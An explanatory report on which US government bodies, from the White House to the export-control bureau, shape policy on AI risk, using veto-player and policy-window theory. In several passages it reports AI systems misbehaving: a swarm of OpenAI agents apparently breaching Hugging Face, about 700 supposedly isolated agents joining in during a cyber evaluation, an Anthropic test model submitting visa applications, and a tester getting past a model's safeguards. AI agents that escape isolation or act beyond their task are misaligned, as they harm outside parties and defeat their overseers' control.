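# Which government bodies and careers most influence AI risk policy, and how this differs between countries

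## What gives a government body influence over AI risk

Governments try to reduce the risks of advanced AI through many separate bodies with different powers: the offices of presidents and prime ministers, ministries, legislatures, regulators, testing institutes and, in China, organs of the ruling party. An export-control office can stop a shipment of chips to a foreign buyer but cannot require a domestic company to test its models. A legislature can require such tests, but may take years to agree to do so. A *venue* is a government body in which people can make, block or carry out a decision about AI, and a *lever* is a specific power that it holds, such as licensing exports or spending money. A venue's influence depends on its levers, on who else must consent before it can use them, and on when it tries to use them.

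### Risks and levers

Most concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic misuse means that a person or group uses such a model to cause mass harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or shutting down a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop or correct them. Conflict between states over AI could mean a race in which rivals cut corners on safety, or war.

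80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide for people who want to work in policy, pairs each risk with possible remedies. For misuse, it suggests liability rules and insurance schemes that reward companies for stronger safeguards. For conflict between states, it suggests international safety standards and making access to the most advanced chips conditional on good security. For AI takeover, the extreme form of loss of control, it suggests mandatory evaluations before deployment and research funding for systems that outsiders can audit. These pairings are examples, and one policy often addresses several risks. For instance, a test showing that a model can plan a cyberattack is relevant to both criminal misuse and loss of control.

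| Lever | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Officials probe a model for dangerous abilities | A result changes nothing until someone acts on it |
| Binding rules | A law or regulation obliges developers to test, report or hold back | Slow to write, and useless without enforcement |
| Export controls | A licensing office decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced chips | Does little about models that companies train at home |
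| Procurement | Government sets conditions on the AI it buys | A developer can turn the contract down |
| Research funding | Public money pays for work on safer systems | Results may arrive too late |
| Liability | Courts make companies pay for harm | A catastrophe may cost more than any company owns |
| Incident response | Security agencies contain an attack or a failure | Begins after something has gone wrong |
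| Diplomacy | States agree on standards or warning channels | Rivals must consent, and can cheat |

Government bodies that influence AI through funding differ enormously in how much they spend. According to 80,000 Hours, US departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024 and $69 million on national AI research institutes. An official who writes safety conditions into defence contracts therefore works with far more money than one who writes them into the institutes' grants.

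### Formal and informal power

Formal power is legal authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, can block exports of AI chips, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies. Informal power covers coordination, argument and influence over what other people work on, and nobody has to obey it. White House offices cannot make laws, but as 80,000 Hours points out, they can broker compromises among agencies and steer them towards the president's priorities.

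Much informal power seems to come from officials' lack of time. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, an organiser's notes on talks by about a dozen policy professionals, describes senior officials who face more crises than they have time to think about. They therefore rely on people they trust, lobbyists and short summaries, and they rarely have time to turn a vague idea into a workable measure. This gives an advantage to someone who brings a specific text to an official with the authority to adopt it. The notes are second-hand and the speakers anonymous, so they are better evidence of how influence can work than of how often it works that way.

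They also include a warning against judging a body's influence by its prestige. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy controls little funding, so it is a poor place to ask for money for pandemic preparedness. Congressional science and intelligence committees care about different aspects of AI and have different powers to act on them. Coordination does not reliably overcome these differences. One official told the organiser that large efforts across agencies have "complicated success, if they have success at all".

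An AI safety or security institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually depends on informal power because it cannot regulate. If its staff find that a model has a dangerous ability, they can publish the result, warn the developer or brief a minister, but someone else decides whether the model stays off the market.

### Four tests for comparing venues

The first factor is *authority over the lever*, meaning whether the people in a venue can use the lever themselves or must persuade others to use it.

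*Speed* matters because an AI incident may unfold in hours. Twelve days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush signed an executive order (a president's written direction to the executive branch) that created sanctions to freeze the assets of terrorist organisations. Congress moved quickly by its own standards, but still took about a month and a half to pass the PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance and police powers.

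*Durability* is how long the result lasts. A later president can revoke an executive order, but a statute (a law passed by a legislature) stays in force until it expires, the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. US chip policy shows how executive action can change between presidents. In his first term, President Trump mainly blacklisted particular Chinese firms. President Biden extended the restrictions to whole categories of advanced chips, and in 2025 Trump rolled back the broad controls.

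The fourth test is *how many other bodies can block the measure*. Each stage at which a person or body can stop it is a veto point. Stand-alone bills face so many veto points in Congress that their sponsors often attach them to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence bill, which legislators feel obliged to enact.

Policies that can be adopted quickly tend to be less durable. If an official can adopt a policy alone, a successor can usually drop it the same way, while the obstacles that delay a statute also protect it once it has passed. Speed matters more in an emergency, but durability matters more for testing duties because companies must hire staff and plan releases around them. A testing institute may act quickly and face few vetoes but still lack authority.

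### Veto players

Political scientists use the idea of veto players to explain why policy is much harder to change in some political systems than in others. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree to a policy change for it to happen. A constitution creates institutional veto players, such as the US president, House and Senate. Party politics creates partisan ones, such as the members of a governing coalition.

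A made-up example shows the mechanism. Suppose the strictness of AI testing rules runs from 0 to 10, current law stands at 2, and the president, House and Senate would ideally choose 3, 6 and 8. Each will accept any rule closer to its ideal than the present one. The president therefore accepts anything between 2 and 4, the House anything between 2 and 10, and the Senate anything above 2. Only rules between 2 and 4 suit everyone. Tsebelis calls this set of possible replacements the *winset* of the status quo. If a new president's ideal is 1, the winset is empty and the law stays at 2, however strongly the two chambers favour stricter rules. (In the real United States, two-thirds of each chamber can override a presidential veto.)

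Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally. Unity matters because a disciplined chamber offers fewer ways to assemble a majority than a divided one. The order of moves also matters. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) uses the term "agenda setter" for a player who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the example with a winset from 2 to 4, a House with that power would propose something just under 4, and a president would propose 3. An agenda setter has less influence over the outcome when the winset is smaller.

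Much of the supporting evidence concerns the passage of laws. In his 1995 article, Tsebelis reported Amie Kreppel's finding that Italian governments with more parties produced fewer laws after the Second World War. He also drew on Ellen Immergut's comparison of health reforms. These succeeded in Sweden and the French Fifth Republic, where Tsebelis counts one veto player, and failed in Switzerland and the French Fourth Republic, where he counts several. David Jones's results for the US fit less neatly. He found that divided government had no effect on the number of important laws, while sharper conflict between the parties in the House reduced it.

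The theory does not predict which way policy will move. Tsebelis writes that institutions "are like shells", meaning that the policies they produce depend on who occupies them. A country with many veto players keeps running the deficits it is used to, whether high or low. By the same reasoning, many veto players would make a strong AI law hard to pass and, once passed, hard to repeal. A government that nobody can block may still not act on AI risk, because it may have other priorities.

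Tsebelis uses "status quo" as a convenient term for whatever happens if nobody agrees, and he notes in general terms that this can be worse than the present. When AI models improve every few months, an unchanged law applies to a different situation, so deadlock causes problems that would not arise in a field that stood still.

### Four kinds of political system

In a presidential system, voters elect the executive and the legislature separately, and neither can normally dismiss the other over a policy dispute. In the United States, a law ordinarily needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so large legislative changes are difficult. Tsebelis expects bureaucrats and judges to act more independently where legislators struggle to overrule them, which is one reason to study American agencies and courts as well as Congress.

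In a parliamentary system, the government depends on the legislature's support and usually controls the legislature's agenda. Tsebelis cites data showing that governments introduced more than 90 per cent of bills in over half of the countries covered. He counts Britain under single-party rule as having one veto player, because the House of Lords can delay most bills but not defeat them. Each partner in a coalition can block a measure, so a parliamentary country with several governing parties may behave more like the United States than like Britain. Much of the argument over a bill takes place among ministers before parliament sees it.

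A supranational system makes law for several states at once. In the European Union, the Commission normally proposes laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the directly elected Parliament usually both have to approve them. Because a proposal needs the support of a large share of governments and a majority in Parliament, laws take longer to agree and are hard to undo once passed.

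In a party-state such as China, one party stands above the government, and its leading bodies set the direction for ministries, legislature and courts. Tsebelis says little about such systems, but he gives a charismatic leader in a one-party system as an example of a single decision-maker. Policy then changes whenever the leader's preferences do. This describes the top of the system better than the officials below, who still have to interpret the leadership's wishes and may disagree about them.

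### Policy windows

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is the best-known account of when policy changes, which counting vetoes doesn't show. Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that people think need attention, the policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics stream contains elections, public mood and the motives of those in office. A policy window is a short period when someone can join all three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that the framework suits ambiguous situations, where people can understand the same problem in more than one way.

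A proposal should therefore exist before the crisis. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that attention often moves to another problem before officials can develop a solution from scratch, and that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them. 80,000 Hours gives three famous examples of success, which are the PATRIOT Act, the meat-safety laws passed four months after Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, and the restrictions on cigarette advertising that came nine years after the US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. Because all three ended in a law, they cannot show how often a shock produces nothing. They are also of little help in planning, since the delays range from six weeks to nine years.

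Kingdon's account is therefore better at explaining a policy change afterwards than at forecasting one. It does not predict when the next window will open or which measure will pass through it. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) attributes the theory's popularity to a flexible metaphor that scholars can apply almost anywhere, but regards that flexibility as a weakness too. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards Myanmar, adds that windows vary in size and may be harder to use than the success stories suggest. Anyone who holds a veto can also still block a measure while a window is open.

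For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that it had been attacked. On July 20 OpenAI found that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in during a cyber evaluation. There was now a concrete case of loss of control with a named victim, but it was still open to interpretation, as Kingdon's framework assumes. One could treat it as a computer intrusion, as negligence by one company or as a warning about the whole industry, and each interpretation pointed to a different venue.

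By the second week of September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI itself was asking for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The breach did not prompt all the activity of those weeks. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

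The problem had attention, and at least one large developer was asking for binding rules, but President Trump had rejected AI guardrails by mid-September, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On September 29 he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord needed no vote in Congress, while a statute would have needed the approval of both chambers and, short of an override, the president's signature. The November 2026 midterms could change which party controlled those chambers, but the presidency was not on the ballot.

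## The White House and presidential decisions

A president acting alone can direct the executive branch and make voluntary agreements with companies, such as the September accord. But an executive order must rest on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and it cannot amend the statute or spend money that Congress has not provided. It can require a company to do something only if an existing law lets the government demand it.

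On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their reports, websites and letters. The laws those agencies administer still use the old term, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt.

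### Drafting an executive order

Executive Order 11030, which President Kennedy signed in 1962, sets out the usual procedure for issuing executive orders. White House staff or an agency write a draft and send it to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), with a letter explaining its purpose and legal basis. OMB circulates the draft to the agencies it would affect, and their officials object, suggest wording or ask for later deadlines. Lawyers at the Justice Department then check whether the president has the power to issue it. The Office of the Federal Register checks its form before it goes to the president. After the president signs the order, agencies work through its instructions, which usually name an official, a task and a deadline.

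A president can shorten or skip this procedure because only another executive order requires it. But an agency that never saw the draft may be unable to carry out its part, and an uncaught legal mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

Several offices around the president contribute to AI risk policy. They employ both political appointees, who normally leave with the administration that chose them, and civil servants, who normally stay when the administration changes.

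| Office | Contribution to an AI decision | Approximate size | Political appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Office | The chief of staff, lawyers and policy advisers settle what reaches the president | 404 people in July 2025, down from 565 a year earlier | Nearly everyone |
| National Security Council staff | Brings defence, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies to one position | Congress caps the policy staff at 200 | Traditionally a minority, with most staff on loan from agencies |
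| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Gives technical advice and drafts AI strategy | About 35 people in 2017, over 130 under President Obama | Mainly the senior posts |
| OMB | Runs agency comment, checks costs and writes the rules for agencies' own use of AI | About 500 people | A small share |

When the president changes, almost all White House Office staff leave, while the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) keeps most of its people and their knowledge of how earlier orders worked.

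### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Two presidents have made most US policy on frontier AI since 2023 without new statutes, so this period is a fair test of whether the White House makes policy faster than any other government body and whether its policies are the least likely to last.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on October 30, 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It gave about fifty federal bodies more than a hundred tasks. Its strongest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to report the training run, its security measures and its safety test results. Few if any models had been trained with that much computation when Biden signed the order.

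Bruce Reed, a deputy White House chief of staff, coordinated the work, and Ben Buchanan advised Biden on AI. Buchanan's contribution is hard to isolate because so many offices and agencies worked on the text.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than fifteen months. The reporting duty ended with it. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports regular, but had not finalized it. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, since an agency generally has to repeat the public notice and comment process to repeal one.

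Some of the earlier work survived. Under Biden's order, OMB had told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and check risky uses of AI. Trump's OMB replaced those instructions in April 2025 but kept the officers and some checks for "high-impact" uses. The federal AI testing centre also continued under a new name. The new administration seems to have kept what it found useful and dropped the duty on developers, which it considered a burden.

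### The AI Action Plan

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order giving his advisers 180 days to write an AI plan. OSTP collected more than 10,000 public comments, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations aim to build data centres faster, loosen regulation and export American technology. The few that address severe risks include government evaluations of frontier models for national-security dangers, research into how models work internally, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA.

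The plan had no legal force. Agencies act on such a document because the president's staff press them to, or because a later order, budget or contract requires them to. In the same week, Trump signed three orders that made parts of the plan binding on agencies.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked at OSTP from April to August 2025, describes himself as the plan's primary staff drafter. He was drafting a national strategy within weeks of arriving, which is encouraging for people who expect such influence to take decades in government. He did not have the final say. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, signed the plan with the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser. Without the earlier drafts, it is difficult to tell which recommendations another drafter would have left out.

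### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave only selected partners access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to WHDH's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. White House staff prepared an order under which the government would examine such models before release, and invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on May 21.

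Trump cancelled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. Sacks called Trump to warn that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. White House staff had believed that Sacks supported it, according to *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (Geo News, 2026), which draws on Politico and other outlets. Trump told reporters that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way" of the American lead.

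Twelve days later, on June 2, he signed an order without a ceremony. The original draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Companies had asked for 14, and the signed order allows 30. The callers certainly delayed the order, but the evidence that they also shortened this period is weak. Lennett calls the May and June texts nearly identical, and both ruled out compulsory licensing. Earlier bargaining may have already removed the 90-day limit.

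The order placed duties on agencies and none on developers. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* lists the instructions. Within 30 days:

- The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies could find and repair software weaknesses together.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue directives for protecting civilian government systems.
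- OMB had to look for existing grant money that could pay for AI tools that detect such weaknesses.

A group led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking ability and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, the group had to write a framework for developers to volunteer such models for review. The NSA decides which models qualify.

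The administration finalised the framework in early August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, so the agencies roughly met their deadline. This was about four months after the announcement of Mythos, and Congress rarely acts that fast on technical matters. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that by October officials had used the reviews, which the Commerce Department manages, on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

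Presidential measures on AI have a mixed record of durability. Trump revoked an order that required developers to share test results, but within a year and a half he brought back government examination of frontier models through a scheme in which developers share whole models voluntarily. Events in May 2026 also showed that a presidential measure can collapse overnight without a change of president. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed the June order but told reporters that voluntary frameworks are not enough. He wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous systems.

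### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The September accord, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, fills a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The six companies that signed it promised four layers of control:

1. They monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to get into outside computer systems.
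2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix what it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the board reads the reports of both.

Government officials examine the model under the June framework, whereas under the accord the company chooses and pays the examiner and faces no stated penalty for breaking a promise. Some officials, including Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, think companies have reason to comply anyway. According to Curi, they believe that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors. Securities law could help when an auditor finds a problem and the company conceals it, but it is less useful when a company openly accepts a risk that falls mainly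 on other people.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Four officials lead it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* covers their earlier careers, and CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how they divided the work.

| Leader | Government post | Earlier career | Task on the Force |
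|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of National Intelligence | Chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission; federal prosecutor in New York | Carrying out the accord, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Solicitor general of Virginia; counsel to Senator Mitch McConnell | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defence for research and engineering | Chief business officer of Uber | Incident reporting and response |
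| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Critical infrastructure |

Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles are also members. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* takes these names from the Wall Street Journal's report on the Force's charter. Under the charter, industry remains the main manager of AI risk, and the Force reviews how companies tell the government about hacks and other incidents. It has 120 days to report to the president, though he can extend the Force or pass its work to an agency.

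The Journal's report on the charter emphasizes better federal responses under existing legal powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the Force will examine whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a requirement would be closer to a binding rule than anything else in the charter.

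*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started the 120 days. The report is therefore due on February 12, 2027. Members asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The last comes closest to loss of control. The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to the White House account carried in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

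According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The four leaders warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they had no new penalty to threaten. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, which means using existing laws.

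On December 3 members of the Force met the accord's signatories and obtained deadlines from them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By January 31, 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet these deadlines. Both deadlines fall before the Force's report is due, so its members will know which companies met them when they decide what to recommend.

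### Coordination and access to the president

One argument for running AI policy from the White House is that no department head can give instructions to all the agencies involved. The June order gave work to the Treasury, the Pentagon, the NSA, CISA, OMB and others. Curi describes an administration split between Bessent and Wiles, who have quietly encouraged some oversight, and Sacks and Michael, who fear that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Unless someone settles that disagreement, each agency will follow its own side. Kupor also argues that officials do not yet know enough to write fixed rules, and that a rigid law could be out of date almost immediately. This argument is reasonable for technical thresholds, which become obsolete quickly, but weaker against a duty to report incidents, which would need little revision as models improve.

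Critics reply that a system with one decision-maker gives too much power to whoever can reach him. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build frontier models, and in May they and Sacks took one night to stop an order that White House staff had prepared for signature. Sacks now also has a formal role as co-chair of the council studying AI risks for the Force, and Clayton has said that Sacks will lead the study. Sacks reportedly dismissed the May draft as something only "doomers" wanted, and he will shape the evidence on which the Force relies.

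Still, access to Trump did not decide everything. He signed much the same order twelve days later, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised it. Advisers who favour some oversight can also reach him, including Wiles, who has more access than almost anyone.

Presidential discretion also worries people who want less regulation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the June order a step in the right direction but objected to the NSA director's freedom to decide which models deserve scrutiny. He feared that an administration could use the process against companies it is fighting with, citing Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. A statute with published criteria would reduce both that danger and the danger of lobbying, but it would be slower to adapt.

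Working from the White House has another drawback if the Force recommends legislation. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* cites Politico's reporting that several influential Republican senators heard nothing about the Force before Trump announced it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Her party won both chambers in November, so any bill the Force proposes in February will need Democratic votes.

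## US federal departments and agencies

Federal departments and agencies carry out presidential orders and laws passed by Congress, and they have much discretion over how. For example, if a president tells the Commerce Department to keep advanced chips from China's military, officials there must define "advanced chip," review export license applications and judge whether the stated buyer is the real one.

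### How agencies put a law into practice

An agency normally binds a whole industry by writing a regulation. Its staff draft the text, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews it, and the agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Companies and members of the public submit comments, and the agency answers the main objections in a final rule. This often takes more than a year. Officials have the most freedom over definitions and thresholds, because a statute may use a word such as "significant" and let them set the number. That freedom has shrunk since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

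A licensing rule forbids an activity unless officials permit it. For each application, they decide how closely to check the applicant, what conditions to attach and how long to take. While applicants wait, they cannot go ahead, so a delay has the same effect as a temporary refusal.

Procurement staff write the requirements that a product has to meet. The Commerce Department opened a National AI Center in San Francisco in March 2026 to promote AI exports, and now also wants it to connect AI companies with federal buyers, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wants agencies to try new technology before starting a year-long purchase. Quicker trials would leave less time to check for dangerous behaviour unless staff require those checks before a trial starts.

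Testing agreements depend on consent. Officials and a developer negotiate which models the government sees, how early, and what it may publish.

Officials have the most discretion in enforcement, because no agency can pursue every suspected violation and US courts rarely order an agency to take up a case it has declined.

### Selling H200 chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act exempts most export-control work from the notice-and-comment procedure and from the usual route for challenging an agency in court. BIS can therefore act faster than most regulators and with less explanation.

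Neither Trump's first administration nor Biden's let China buy the most powerful American AI chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, under a plan that included a 25 per cent fee for the US government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales for months.

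BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 by changing how its officials review license applications. Until then they had applied a presumption of denial, refusing an application unless there was a strong reason to grant it. The new rule required them to judge each case on its merits and added security requirements. Licensing officers who disagreed with the president's choice could still examine buyers carefully, but they could no longer refuse by default.

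Two Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, complained to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, that the president was "directing you to approve licenses" for Nvidia AI chip sales to China. According to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, they argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states a policy of restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, and that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications". But the act leaves the executive branch to judge what counts as significant.

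Press reports attributed Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips partly to progress by Huawei, a Chinese company that designs its own AI chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, challenged that evidence. He said Huawei had achieved its gains with a chip it obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next one would probably be worse, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. By his account, the controls were working when Trump relaxed them. Other Republicans defended the sales as part of a larger plan to keep American companies competitive.

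By May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. These included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for more than 30 per cent of the approved chips, which Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. He questioned whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review. Commerce answered that it had followed the January rule.

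None of these chips had shipped by May. In July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that deliveries had begun but were very few, and Nvidia later said it had stopped them. Because a licence permits a sale but doesn't require it, the approvals are good evidence of how BIS used its discretion but not of how much computing power China gained. The public learned the totals only on November 19, when the committee's chair, Brian Mast, used a power in the 2018 act to release licensing records.

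### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing any chips. On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule to restrict this, which means the rule binds companies before BIS takes comments on it. The rule took effect on November 19, and the comment period runs to January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

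Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of chip capability. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips, based on the company's published specifications, which is a small number for a modern data centre. The rule also applies after delivery, so an operator that switches existing chips to a large Chinese customer needs permission. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require a licence whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the recipient has an American parent company.

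This text gives officials considerable discretion. They review applications case by case (The Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026) and can write to individual companies to impose further licence requirements. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, but BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose.

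BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual phrase as a sign that departments disagreed about issuing the rule. The law firm also doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing power was a service its rules didn't cover, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it the missing authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

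In the same document, BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had published in January 2025. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, so for eighteen months the rule stayed on the books with no practical effect.

### The Entity List and Megaspeed

BIS can also put companies on its Entity List, and anyone sending them controlled American goods then needs a licence. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury decides who goes on the list. On November 23, 2026, BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Megaspeed, a data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. BIS cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, and it will generally refuse licences to supply the companies, according to The Star's *Three Malaysia-based entities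 among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The listing came late, as American investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list a month later. BIS listed nobody between October 2025 and that November day, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

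Commerce acted once the case drew more publicity. On October 29 the Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive to be a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang, an accusation that China calls groundless. Treasury Secretary Bessent then complained on television that Commerce "had the pen" but had not acted. The listing came ten days later. Meanwhile, Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days, and members of both parties were trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

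The timing is consistent with outside pressure having prompted BIS to act, though officials may have held back earlier to protect a criminal investigation. Either way, nobody had to veto the listing to stop it, because the officials with the authority to make it did not use that authority.

### A letter that took two AI models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably identify users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately and immediately notifies a single company that it needs a licence. BIS had previously sent such letters to chip exporters, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls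 this the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. A tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks said that this made a working cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

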